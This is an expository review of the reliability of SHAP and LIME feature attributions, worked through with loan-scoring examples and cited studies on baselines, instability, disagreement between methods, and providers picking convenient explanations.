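Calling an attribution unfaithful suggests that there is a correct one it fails to match, and some researchers believe there is. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) develops the argument, familiar from Lundberg and Lee, that only Shapley values have certain desirable properties. An attribution would then be unfaithful if it differed from the exact Shapley values, for instance because of too few samples or a software error. The zeros in the home and guarantor example would be faithful by definition.

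But as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, this gives one true answer for each *v*, and somebody still has to choose *v*.

Others hold that an attribution is true or false only relative to a stated question. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the task first is consistent with this view, as is Madsen and colleagues' definition. On this view, an unfaithful attribution is a wrong answer to a particular question, so the same number can be faithful for one question but not for another.

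| Question about the applicant's home or guarantor | Correct answer for each | Is a contribution of 0 right? |
|---|---|---|
| What is its Shapley share of the difference from the average score? | 0 | yes |
| How much would the score change if the applicant lost it? | 1 point | no |
| What is its share in guaranteeing the score? | 0.5 | no |

A stricter view is that no attribution is fully faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it must be wrong for some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". The home and guarantor model illustrates the loss, because no baseline plus one number per feature can reproduce all four of its scores. On this view, every attribution of a complicated model is unfaithful, so the label is not much use. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure degrees of faithfulness and ask whether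 an attribution is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs.

The relative view fits the evidence best. It explains how the zeros can be both mathematically correct and misleading, and a tolerance like Madsen and colleagues' allows for degrees of faithfulness. Some attributions are still wrong under this view. The outdated loan table, for example, is wrong on all three questions because it assigns 10 points to debt in a model that does not use debt.

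### The model and the world

Even a correct attribution describes only the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% treated the results as evidence about the outside world. One paper, for example, used SHAP values from a predictive model to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. The rate was 16.1% in leading journals.

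To measure this risk, Wang and colleagues created 81 datasets with a known relationship between the features and the outcome, trained predictive models on them, and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect. The results were often good on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted accurately.

The main cause was correlation between features. If income and home ownership usually go together, a model can predict well by relying on either, and a faithful attribution will identify whichever one the model uses. Equally accurate models can therefore have different faithful attributions, which cannot all describe how borrowers actually behave. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses about the world and other methods to test them.

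## What the attribution compares the case with

The loan attribution of +10 for debt and −5 for income explains why the applicant's predicted risk is 45 rather than the average applicant's 40. Every Shapley attribution explains a prediction by comparing it with a baseline in this way. Baseline dependence means that changing the baseline changes the comparison and can therefore change the contributions, even though the model, the applicant and the prediction stay the same.

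### Where the baseline enters the formula

The baseline affects the Shapley value only through *v*(*S*), the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. Written out, SHAP's way of filling the gaps is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\, r_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

where *D* is the background data and *r* is a row drawn from it. The model *f* runs on a composite of the applicant and the row. With no features known, *v* is simply the average prediction over *D*, which is where the gap starts.

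The choice of background distribution *D* therefore determines both the size of the gap and the composite applicants that SHAP uses to divide it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background distribution.

### The same applicant against approved applicants

Someone refused a loan may want a comparison with the people who got one. Suppose the average approved applicant has an income of 70 and a debt of 25, for a risk of 40 − 35 + 25 = 30. The gap is now 15 points, of which income contributes −0.5 × (50 − 70) = +10 and debt contributes 1 × (30 − 25) = +5.

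| | Average applicant as baseline | Average approved applicant as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 40 | 30 |
| Income | −5 | +10 |
| Debt | +10 | +5 |
| Applicant's risk | 45 | 45 |

The attribution to income has changed sign and is now the largest. Both attributions are exact, and both describe a model in which every extra thousand of income lowers the risk by half a point. The applicant earns more than the average applicant but less than the average approved applicant, so their income lowers the risk relative to the first average and raises it relative to the second.

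If the narrator doesn't name the baseline, the two tables produce paragraphs like these:

| Average applicant as baseline | Average approved applicant as baseline |
|---|---|
| The model estimates a 45% risk that you will default. The most important factor was your debt of 30,000, which raised your risk. Your income of 50,000 lowered it. | The model estimates a 45% risk that you will default. The most important factor was your income of 50,000, which raised your risk. Your debt of 30,000 also raised it, but by less. |

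The two paragraphs contradict each other about which factor mattered most and whether income helped or hurt. Each scores 100% for rank, sign and value against its own table, but would score 0% for rank and 50% for sign against the other table. Naming the comparison group in each paragraph removes the contradiction, because the same income can lower someone's risk relative to all applicants and raise it relative to approved ones.

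Merrick and Taly (2020) made the same comparison with real loans in *The Explanation Game*, a title later also used by Létoffé and colleagues. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, using data from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, and explained why a high-income borrower received a score of 0.28, high enough for a refusal.

| | All applicants as baseline | Accepted applicants as baseline |
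|---|---|---|
| Average score of the baseline | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Address | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | +0.02 |

The change is milder than in the invented loan example, because recently opened accounts rank first either way and no contribution changes sign. But three features that contributed nothing now contribute noticeably, and a narrator limited to three features would now mention the debt-to-income ratio. Merrick and Taly assumed a cut-off that accepted only 15% of applications, so the lender would also refuse most of the people in the baseline of all applicants.

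Larger changes do occur. Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline, and Sarpong and Commey cite a finding that replacing a baseline of zeros with an average one can change the sign of most features' attributions.

### What the word "average" can hide

"Compared with the average" can refer to the model's prediction for an average applicant or to the average of its predictions for all applicants. Both are 40 in the linear loan model, but they can differ in other models. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, gives the example of a model that outputs (*x*₁ − 1)² + *x*₂, where both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average input produces an output of 1, while the average output is 2. The choice of starting point therefore changes the total difference that an attribution divides among the features.

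Even the baseline's prediction does not identify the baseline, because different baselines can have the same prediction. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 30 has a risk of 40 − 30 + 30 = 40, the same as the average applicant. Against this baseline, income contributes +5 and debt contributes 0. A narrator's phrase "compared with a typical risk of 40%" would fit both this attribution and the original one, in which debt was the main reason.

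A third difficulty comes from averaging over many background rows. Merrick and Taly proved that a feature's contribution against a whole background dataset is the average of its contributions against each row alone. Suppose half the background rows have an income of 30 and half have an income of 70. The applicant's income of 50 contributes −10 against the lower-income rows and +10 against the higher-income rows, so its average contribution is 0. A narrator would report that income made no difference, although it made a difference of 10 points in every comparison.

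Merrick and Taly found a case like this in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day contributed only 3 on average, while temperature contributed 47. But in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual rows, the hour had the largest contribution of any feature. They recommend checking how widely the contributions vary before relying on the average.

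### Filling in features that go together

Choosing the background data still leaves open how to fill in the missing features, the choice that decided earlier whether an unused postcode got credit. The formula above uses independent filling, also called marginal or interventional, which ignores the known features. Conditional filling takes them into account:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

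The two give the same result if the features are independent, but income and debt often rise together. Suppose the bank's applicants still average 40 in income and 20 in debt, but those who earn 50 owe 30 on average, and those who owe 30 earn 45 on average.

| Features known | Risk with independent filling | Risk with conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 40 |
| income | 35 | 45 |
| debt | 50 | 47.5 |
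| income and debt | 45 | 45 |

With conditional filling, revealing income first raises the risk by 5, and revealing it second lowers the risk by 2.5, so its contribution is the mean, +1.25. Debt's contribution is the mean of +7.5 and 0, or +3.75. Income's contribution has again changed from negative to positive, this time with the baseline risk unchanged at 40.

Income's attribution is positive, at +1.25, because an income of 50 suggests a debt of 30, which raises the predicted risk. The attribution includes all the information that income gives about the prediction, including information about debt. If a narrator described this as "your income raised your risk", the applicant might wrongly conclude that a lower income would reduce the predicted risk.

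Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent filling is the right way to explain a model. A model's inputs cause its output, and setting one input by hand leaves the others as they were. Conditional filling instead treats the known value as an observation, which changes what to expect of the other features. Their example is a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, with data in which the two yes-or-no features are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average output. Independent filling assigns all of that 0.5 to the first feature, while conditional filling assigns 0.25 to each, including the one the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues therefore think Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with conditional filling and use independent filling only as an approximation.

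Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression (*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, 2019). The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional filling also gave credit to the other seven. They also found that conditional filling breaks down when data are sparse. If each of a patient's values is unique in the dataset, any one of them identifies that patient's row, so every feature receives an equal share of the credit. Smoothing the data avoids this, but the contributions then depend on the amount of smoothing.

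Conditional filling can also obscure discrimination. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company's hiring model that recommends all men and no women, regardless of lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, conditional filling attributes 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability. A faithful narration of those numbers would present the model as relying equally on both.

Supporters of conditional filling object that independent filling runs the model on people who could not exist. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that the model's output for implausible combinations of feature values has little practical relevance and can mislead. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Sarpong and Commey, however, recommend independent filling as the default for tree-based models of tabular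 data, so there is still no agreed convention.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues tried to settle the matter by looking at applications. On Lending Club data, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. This was almost guaranteed, because they used a logistic regression. Its log-odds are linear, so a feature's contribution under independent filling is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. Still, the test is close to what an applicant wants to know.

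Conditional filling did better in their other experiment. They simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional filling spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Chen and colleagues add that conditional filling can help reveal when a model relies on substitutes for a sensitive feature its builders left out.

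Independent filling is the better choice for a narration to a loan applicant, because the applicant will read "your income raised your risk" as a claim about how the model uses income. It still has the problem of unrealistic inputs discussed earlier. The attribution table looks the same under either method, so it cannot be used to identify which one produced the narrator's numbers.

### Software defaults and narration prompts

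The baseline may be a setting that nobody looked at. *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, part of Amazon's SageMaker Clarify documentation, calls the choice of baseline "crucial". But if the user doesn't supply one, Clarify computes it from the input dataset with K-means or K-prototypes, which summarise many rows by a few representative ones. Hwang and colleagues note that such a summary defines different Shapley values from the full dataset.

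AWS also suggests baselines for narrower questions. A college could compare a rejected applicant with others from a similar demographic background, and set features that nobody can act on to the applicant's own values in the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest something similar for loans, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit in the explanation.

This is sensible for advice, but if the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age contributes zero, however heavily the model relies on it. A narrator given this zero without the baseline could mistakenly report that age played no part in the decision.

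Published narration prompts often omit the baseline. The table that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give their narrator includes training-set averages but no baseline, and *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* uses the same columns. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) lists the model type, the prediction, the ranked features, and fidelity and stability scores, but no baseline.

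Readers can easily mistake the column of averages for the attribution's baseline. A narration in *An Agentic Approach* describes ball possession of 64% as "well above the average of 50%" and then states its effect, so a reader may assume the effect was measured from 50%. That may be roughly right if the background data resemble the training set, but the prompt doesn't establish that they do.

The prompt used by Van den Bulck and colleagues gives the averages of accepted applicants only, but an attribution could compare the case with a different group. Suppose a bank used such averages with SHAP values computed against all applicants. For the loan applicant, the table would show an income of 50, an average of 70 and a contribution of −5. A faithful narrator would have to write that an income well below the average for approved applicants lowered the risk of default, which would make no sense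 even though every entry in the table was correct.

One published prompt, in *From XAI to Stories* (2026), does better because it includes the base value. The narrator explains a forecast of 175.44 kWh for a household's weekly electricity use and receives the line "Base Value: 152.00 kWh". It writes that the forecast is about 15% above "the typical weekly average of 152 kWh". This gives the reader a starting point, although a SHAP base value is an average of the model's predictions, not of the household's actual consumption. The reader can also check how much of the difference the listed contributions explain. The five printed in the example add up to only +5.35 of the 23.44 kWh above the base value, so most of the difference must come from features whose contributions the example does not show.

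### Which layer the fault belongs to

Neither table in the loan example misdescribes the model, so baseline dependence alone is not a failure of attribution faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey consider it "the correct behaviour" unless researchers do not state their baseline or present the attribution as canonical. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) similarly advises reporting the baseline with the attribution, and Hentschel calls the distinction between backgrounds "not mathematical but interpretational". On this account, "Your income raised your risk" is incomplete because it does not state the baseline used for comparison.

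The narrator cannot name a baseline it never received. Leaving the baseline out does not count against narration faithfulness either, because the prose still matches the table. Both the attribution and the narration pass their checks, yet the reader can come away with a false belief about the model. The responsibility lies with whoever designed the table. If the table did include the baseline and the narrator omitted it, the narrator would be at fault, but scores for rank, sign and value would not reveal the omission.

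A narration can state its baseline and still be of little use if the baseline is a poor choice. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a well-educated person a low chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. When they drew baseline values uniformly from the possible range, capital gains contributed −0.79 and no other feature contributed more than 0.04 in either direction. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the dataset. When they used the real data as the baseline, capital gains contributed only −0.03, and marital status contributed the most, at −0.10. A narration of the first result that disclosed the uniform baseline would have been true but not very useful.

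This is a fault in the attribution, at least if attributions are true or false relative to a question. Contributions measured from the average applicant explain exactly why this applicant's risk differs from the average, but they are a poor explanation of why the bank refused this person and accepted others. Merrick and Taly therefore want the comparison to be chosen by the person receiving the explanation, not treated as a technical detail of the method.

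Hentschel also starts from the question, but wants a fixed procedure for choosing background data to suit it. To explain why an output differs from the model's average, he selects real rows whose predictions are each close to that average. An ordinary background dataset may have the right average only because very high and very low predictions cancel out. In a test on handwritten digits, the outputs for 100 images chosen this way averaged 0.16 from the model's overall mean, by his measure of distance, compared with 0.27 for 100 random images and 2.13 for a plain black image. The same procedure could select applicants close to a bank's cut-off for approval.

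His method still combines the applicant's values with those of other people, so it can create unrealistic applicants. The "canonical" background in his title is canonical for only one question. A bank can choose among several reasonable questions, which gives it some control over the reasons it reports. To avoid discussing income, it can compare the applicant with the average applicant, truthfully disclose that comparison, and give debt as the main reason. The applicant would have no way of knowing that income is the main reason in a comparison with approved borrowers.

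Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing a baseline and interpreting its effect add to the "cognitive load" of an explanation. When no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over many, but then contributions can again cancel out. A bank could instead report both comparisons, but the paragraph would be longer, and the same income would lower the risk in one comparison and raise it in the other.

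## When a second run or a second method gives other reasons

A bank that has settled on a comparison group can still get different reasons for the same decision. The attribution may change when the same method runs again on the same model and input, which is called rerun instability. Two methods may also rank the features differently or give a feature different signs, even with the same model and input, which is called method disagreement. Both are easy to confuse with disagreement between equally accurate models, where the model itself changes.

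| | Model | Method | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun instability | same | same | random sampling |
| Method disagreement | same | different | what each method measures |
| Disagreement between models | different | same | how each model works |

The bank's old and new loan models illustrate disagreement between models. The old one uses income and debt, the new one uses only income, and both predict a risk of 45 for the applicant and 40 for the average applicant. SHAP gives income −5 and debt +10 for the old model, but income +5 and debt 0 for the new one. Even if the two models predicted equally well for all past borrowers, each attribution would be correct for its own model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) investigates this case by applying SHAP to different models that make the same predictions. Rerun instability and method disagreement involve only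 one model, so any difference between its attributions must come from how they were computed.

### One run in five

SHAP software usually compares the applicant with a random sample of the background data, because using every row takes too long. Suppose the background data covers the bank's current borrowers, whose incomes average 48 with a standard deviation of 25. If the software uses all of them, the applicant's income of 50 contributes −0.5 × (50 − 48) = −1.

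The average income varies slightly between samples of 100 borrowers, with a standard error of 25/√100 = 2.5. The standard error of the contribution is therefore 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, which is larger than the contribution itself. In about 21% of samples, the average income exceeds 50 and the contribution becomes positive, so a faithful narrator would write that the applicant's income raised the risk. Two separate runs would give opposite signs about a third of the time.

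| Rows in the sample | Standard error of income's contribution | Runs with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 21% |
| 400 | 0.63 | 5% |
| 1,600 | 0.31 | 0.07% |

Debt's contribution is much more stable. If the borrowers' debts average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, debt contributes +10 with a standard error of 1, so it stays positive and ranks first in practically every run. Sampling mostly changes the signs of contributions close to zero and the order of contributions close to each other.

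Adding up the contributions does not reveal the problem. In every run they sum exactly to 45 minus the average risk of that run's sample, and the attribution is exact for those 100 borrowers. It is wrong only as an estimate for the whole group. Fixing the random seed does not help either, because the software then draws the same sample every time. If that sample is among the fifth that give the wrong sign, the applicant will get the wrong sign however often the bank repeats the calculation.

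Randomness can come from more than the background. With many features, general-purpose SHAP also samples coalitions, and LIME samples perturbed copies of the input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than Kernel SHAP. For models built from decision trees, Sarpong and Commey point to TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values quickly without sampling coalitions. Its results will still change between runs if the user samples the background.

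### Five runs for every borrower

In an early paper, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and recomputed its SHAP values 100 times at each of several background sizes. For most features, the variance of the SHAP values with 1,000 background rows was less than a tenth of the variance with 100 rows. The rankings of the most and least important features varied less than the rankings of those in the middle.

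Hwang and colleagues wanted to know whether such changes come from the explanation or from the model, since researchers often retrain the model and rerun SHAP together. They used one random seed to train the model and another to choose the background rows, so they could change either while holding the other fixed. They made five runs of each kind with 100 background rows and compared every pair, which gives ten comparisons per person.

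The experiments covered five types of model and four main datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people in Virginia) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the attributions more than resampling the background did. On the two large ones, resampling had the larger effect. A bank with plenty of data may therefore have a stable model whose explanations still change when the background is resampled.

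The following figures are for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, when only the background seed changed.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different top-three features | Pairs of runs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the five runs disagreed on the leading feature for 67.7% of borrowers. That dataset has ten features, so the software evaluated all 1,024 coalitions, and the changes must come from the background rows. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, of which the software used at most 1,024. When the background was the entire training set, the top three features still changed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks, probably because the software sampled coalitions.

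The FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit is the worst of these cases. Using 1,600 background rows instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. CTE, which selects more representative rows, reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% without adding rows.

Computing time is a weaker reason for small samples than it seems. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers using 100 rows, or about ten seconds per borrower. That time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so 1,600 rows would take under three minutes per borrower. This is a long time in a study of thousands of people, but it is practical for a letter explaining a refused loan.

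### Small distances and different reasons

Researchers often measure stability by the distance between two lists of contributions. By this measure Hwang and colleagues found almost nothing wrong: the share of pairs above their threshold rounded to 0% on every dataset. Suppose four features contribute 0.052, 0.050, 0.048 and 0.046 in one run, and 0.046, 0.048, 0.050 and 0.052 in the next. The distance is

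$$\sqrt{0.006^2 + 0.002^2 + 0.002^2 + 0.006^2} \approx 0.009$$

which is tiny, but the order has reversed. A narrator that receives only the top three would drop the first feature and add the fourth.

The 0% is also partly due to the threshold. Hwang and colleagues derived it from random lists whose contributions total 0.4, a total they used for every dataset. For ten features, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. In Give Me Some Credit, only 6.7% of borrowers get into serious arrears, so most predicted risks are low and the features' contributions have a small total. The difference between two attributions could be large for that dataset and still fall below the threshold.

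Rankings can also miss large changes in the values behind them. Patel replaced the exact values of one numerical feature with coarse bands. In 45% to 94% of cases, the SHAP values changed substantially although the predicted class did not. The rankings hardly changed, and the top three features stayed the same. A bank that reports the size of each feature's contribution as well as the main reasons would need to check both the values and the rankings.

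Attributions can be unstable even when the model is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) with uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable attributions, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit, the confident ones could be just as unstable or worse. This can happen because the ranking of features depends on the gaps between their contributions, and a very low predicted risk can leave all the contributions small and close together.

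A confident refusal can also have an unstable explanation. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk. In one SHAP run, the top three features were the credit amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, checking account and credit history. Over five runs, the contribution of the credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank ranged from first to sixth. No feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is unusual. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But a bank that runs SHAP only once cannot tell whether an applicant's explanation is stable.

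### Steady but far from the full data

A method that gives the same answer every time may not solve the problem. Hwang and colleagues found that summarizing the background data with k-means, which Amazon's Clarify can do by default, greatly reduced the changes between runs. They then compared the resulting attributions with those computed from the full training data.

For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with K-means and 6% with randomly chosen rows. K-means also varied least between runs, so anyone who chose the most stable method would have chosen the one furthest from the full-data result.

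The summary defines a different baseline, so the K-means result is not necessarily a computing error. The mistake is presenting that result as a comparison with the bank's borrowers.

Rerunning a method shows only how much its results vary by chance. If the contributions change between runs, one run is weak evidence about any of them, and an average over many runs is better. Even if they stay the same, the baseline may be unsuitable or the method may measure something the applicant did not ask about.

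### A different order from LIME

SHAP and LIME agreed on the loan applicant earlier because LIME switched features off by setting them to their averages. LIME can also treat a number such as income as continuous. It then varies the input around the applicant's values, measures each feature in standard deviations and fits a linear model to the results, so its coefficients are in different units from SHAP values.

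Suppose the standard deviation is 25 for income and 10 for debt, LIME doesn't sort the numbers into bands, and the penalty its software places on large coefficients is negligible. The original loan model is linear, so the fit is exact and each coefficient is the model's weight times the standard deviation. This gives −0.5 × 25 = −12.5 for income and 1 × 10 = +10 for debt.

| | SHAP against the average applicant | LIME per standard deviation |
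|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −12.5 |
| Debt | +10 | +10 |
| Leading feature | debt | income |

Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP divides up the gap in risk between this applicant and the average applicant. LIME measures how much the risk changes when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The applicant's income is 10 above average, or 0.4 standard deviations, so LIME's −12.5 corresponds to SHAP's −5 (−12.5 × 0.4 = −5). Debt is exactly one standard deviation above average, so its two figures are the same.

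For this linear model, LIME gives every applicant the same two numbers. If an applicant has an income of 30, below the average of 40, SHAP gives that income +5 because earning less than average raises the predicted risk. LIME still gives it −12.5. If the attribution table labelled that figure a "contribution", a narrator could faithfully write that a below-average income lowered the risk. The LIME coefficient is a correct slope, but that sentence would be a false explanation of why this person's risk is high or low.

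*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the purpose and use of a common form of explanation determine what it claims, and that the form itself does not. For example, a bar beside the word "income" may stand for a share of a gap or for a slope, and someone has to specify which before its accuracy can be checked.

### How people came to measure disagreement

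The standard measures of disagreement between explanations come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since the methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

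Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four use the top *k* features of each attribution, and the last two use any set of features the user selects. The right-hand column shows each measure applied to the loan table above, with both features included.

| Measure | Definition | SHAP and LIME on the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top *k* features that the attributions have in common | 1 |
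| Rank agreement | share in common and at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share in common and with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | share in common with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same relative order | 0 |

The same two methods can agree perfectly by one measure and not at all by another. High feature agreement is especially easy to get when a model has few features. With seven features, for example, any two lists of five must share at least three.

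Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. They ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than usual, so differences between runs explain little of the disagreement they found. On a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was greater on German Credit, which has more features, and greater still on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. LIME and Kernel SHAP did agree closely on images, where their rankings of image regions had a correlation of 0.90.

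They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Later measurements of how well SHAP and LIME agree vary widely. On German Credit, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared six of its top ten features with three versions of SHAP, which agreed with one another on all ten. Pratama and Tseng found that the two methods shared eight of ten features in their credit audit, but in a different order. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found that they shared one to four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of the disease.

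Agreement between methods also depends on the type of model. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which classifies eye movements from electrical signals, reports a rank correlation between SHAP and LIME of 0.83 for a random forest and 0.24 for a single decision tree. Part of that gap may arise because the study compared LIME explanations of selected cases with SHAP rankings for the whole dataset.

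*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports the lowest figure, with no two explanation methods having a rank correlation above 0.11. It concludes that there is no theoretical reason to expect SHAP and LIME to converge. This is right for complicated models and default settings, but there is reason to expect them to converge when the model is linear and both methods use the same baseline and units, as in the first loan calculation.

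### What disagreement can and cannot establish

Once a question is fixed, at most one of two conflicting numbers can be correct. If the applicant asks how much of the gap from the average applicant is due to income, the answer is −5, not −12.5. Sometimes neither number is correct. In the home and guarantor example, SHAP gave the home a contribution of 0 and LIME with equal weights gave it −1, but having the home raises this applicant's score by 1.

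Before reporting that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and treat the same things as features. The second step is to compare their baselines and their ways of filling in missing features, and the third is to measure each method's sampling error against a run with many more samples. The disagreement is substantive only if all of these match. The loan example fails at the second step, since LIME's slope involves no comparison with the average applicant. By this standard, many published disagreements compare different quantities, and Sarpong and Commey hold that such differences reflect the user's choices, not the model.

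Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove for a broad family of methods that disagreements come from interactions between groups of features. These interactions are a property of the model, so if SHAP and LIME still disagree once their units and baselines match, the disagreement can be a useful warning that one number per feature will not describe the model well. In the home and guarantor example, it would have been a better warning than either attribution alone.

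Laberge and Ahmad propose to reduce disagreement by grouping features that interact. If the bank treated the home and the guarantor as one feature, its SHAP contribution would be the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average, which is 0. This would remove the disagreement about how to divide the credit between them, but the applicant would still not learn that losing either one would change the score.

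### Why agreement is not confirmation

Some researchers use agreement between methods as a check. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME gave the same top three features: a measure of heart function, diabetes and age. The paper calls these "indisputably the core predictors, independent of explanation methodology".

Agreement between two methods does not show that either describes the model in use. In the example of the outdated loan software, if the bank ran both SHAP and LIME on the old model, with features switched to their averages, both would give income −5 and debt +10, even though the bank no longer uses that model. Methods can also share a weakness. A model built to conceal its use of a feature, like those of Slack and colleagues, could make both give wrong attributions.

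Agreement between methods still makes it less likely that a result comes from a quirk of one method, and it is stronger evidence when the methods differ more. It does not protect against an error they share, such as the wrong model, an unsuitable baseline or unrealistic inputs.

A model's builder can also deliberately make explanation methods agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks with a penalty whenever two gradient methods disagreed. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, neither of which was part of the penalty, rose from 56% to 79%, with a small loss of accuracy. They suggest that the training may make the model more linear, which would leave the methods less to disagree about. The training does change the model, possibly for the better, but Schwarzschild and colleagues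 say that consensus does not make a model more interpretable.

Agreement across models needs the same caution. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME to 27 almost equally accurate models of wine quality and got the same top feature from all of them in practically every case. SHAP's results varied more. The paper interprets LIME's perfect score as a lack of divergence rather than as validation, since a method that tends to pick the same feature for every model would score just as well.

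### A provider with a preference

A bank that can get several defensible explanations can pick the one it likes. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways to do this without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch to another method, change the settings of the same method, or rerun a method with a random component until it gives a suitable explanation. They stress that the chosen explanation would remain "technically correct".

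In the loan example, a bank could choose its reasons with little effort. It could use SHAP to put debt first or LIME to put income first. To list income among the reasons for a refusal, it could keep using SHAP with 100-row samples and rerun it until income raised the risk. That would take about five runs on average, and ten runs would produce at least one such result 91% of the time. The narrator would then describe the chosen table accurately and score 100% for rank, sign and value.

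Goethals and colleagues mostly use the example of counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant which changes would have reversed the decision. For one person refused credit in an Australian dataset, different algorithms gave widely different advice, and a lender could bring any feature into the explanation by switching between them. A lender that favoured one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant to double their income and never mention the group. They say a provider might also choose explanations to avoid blame for a faulty system, promote a political belief or steer people towards purchases that benefit the provider.

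How much this matters depends on whose interests are at stake. A data scientist debugging the company's own model gains from seeing several explanations and has no reason to hide any. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination sees only what the bank chooses to show, and the bank may have reason to hide some explanations. There is little direct evidence of how often providers choose explanations to suit themselves, and Goethals and colleagues present scenarios rather than actual cases. The arbitrary choices that Krishna and colleagues observed show that even people with no motive to abuse it have this freedom to choose. The same freedom exists when software selects a method automatically.

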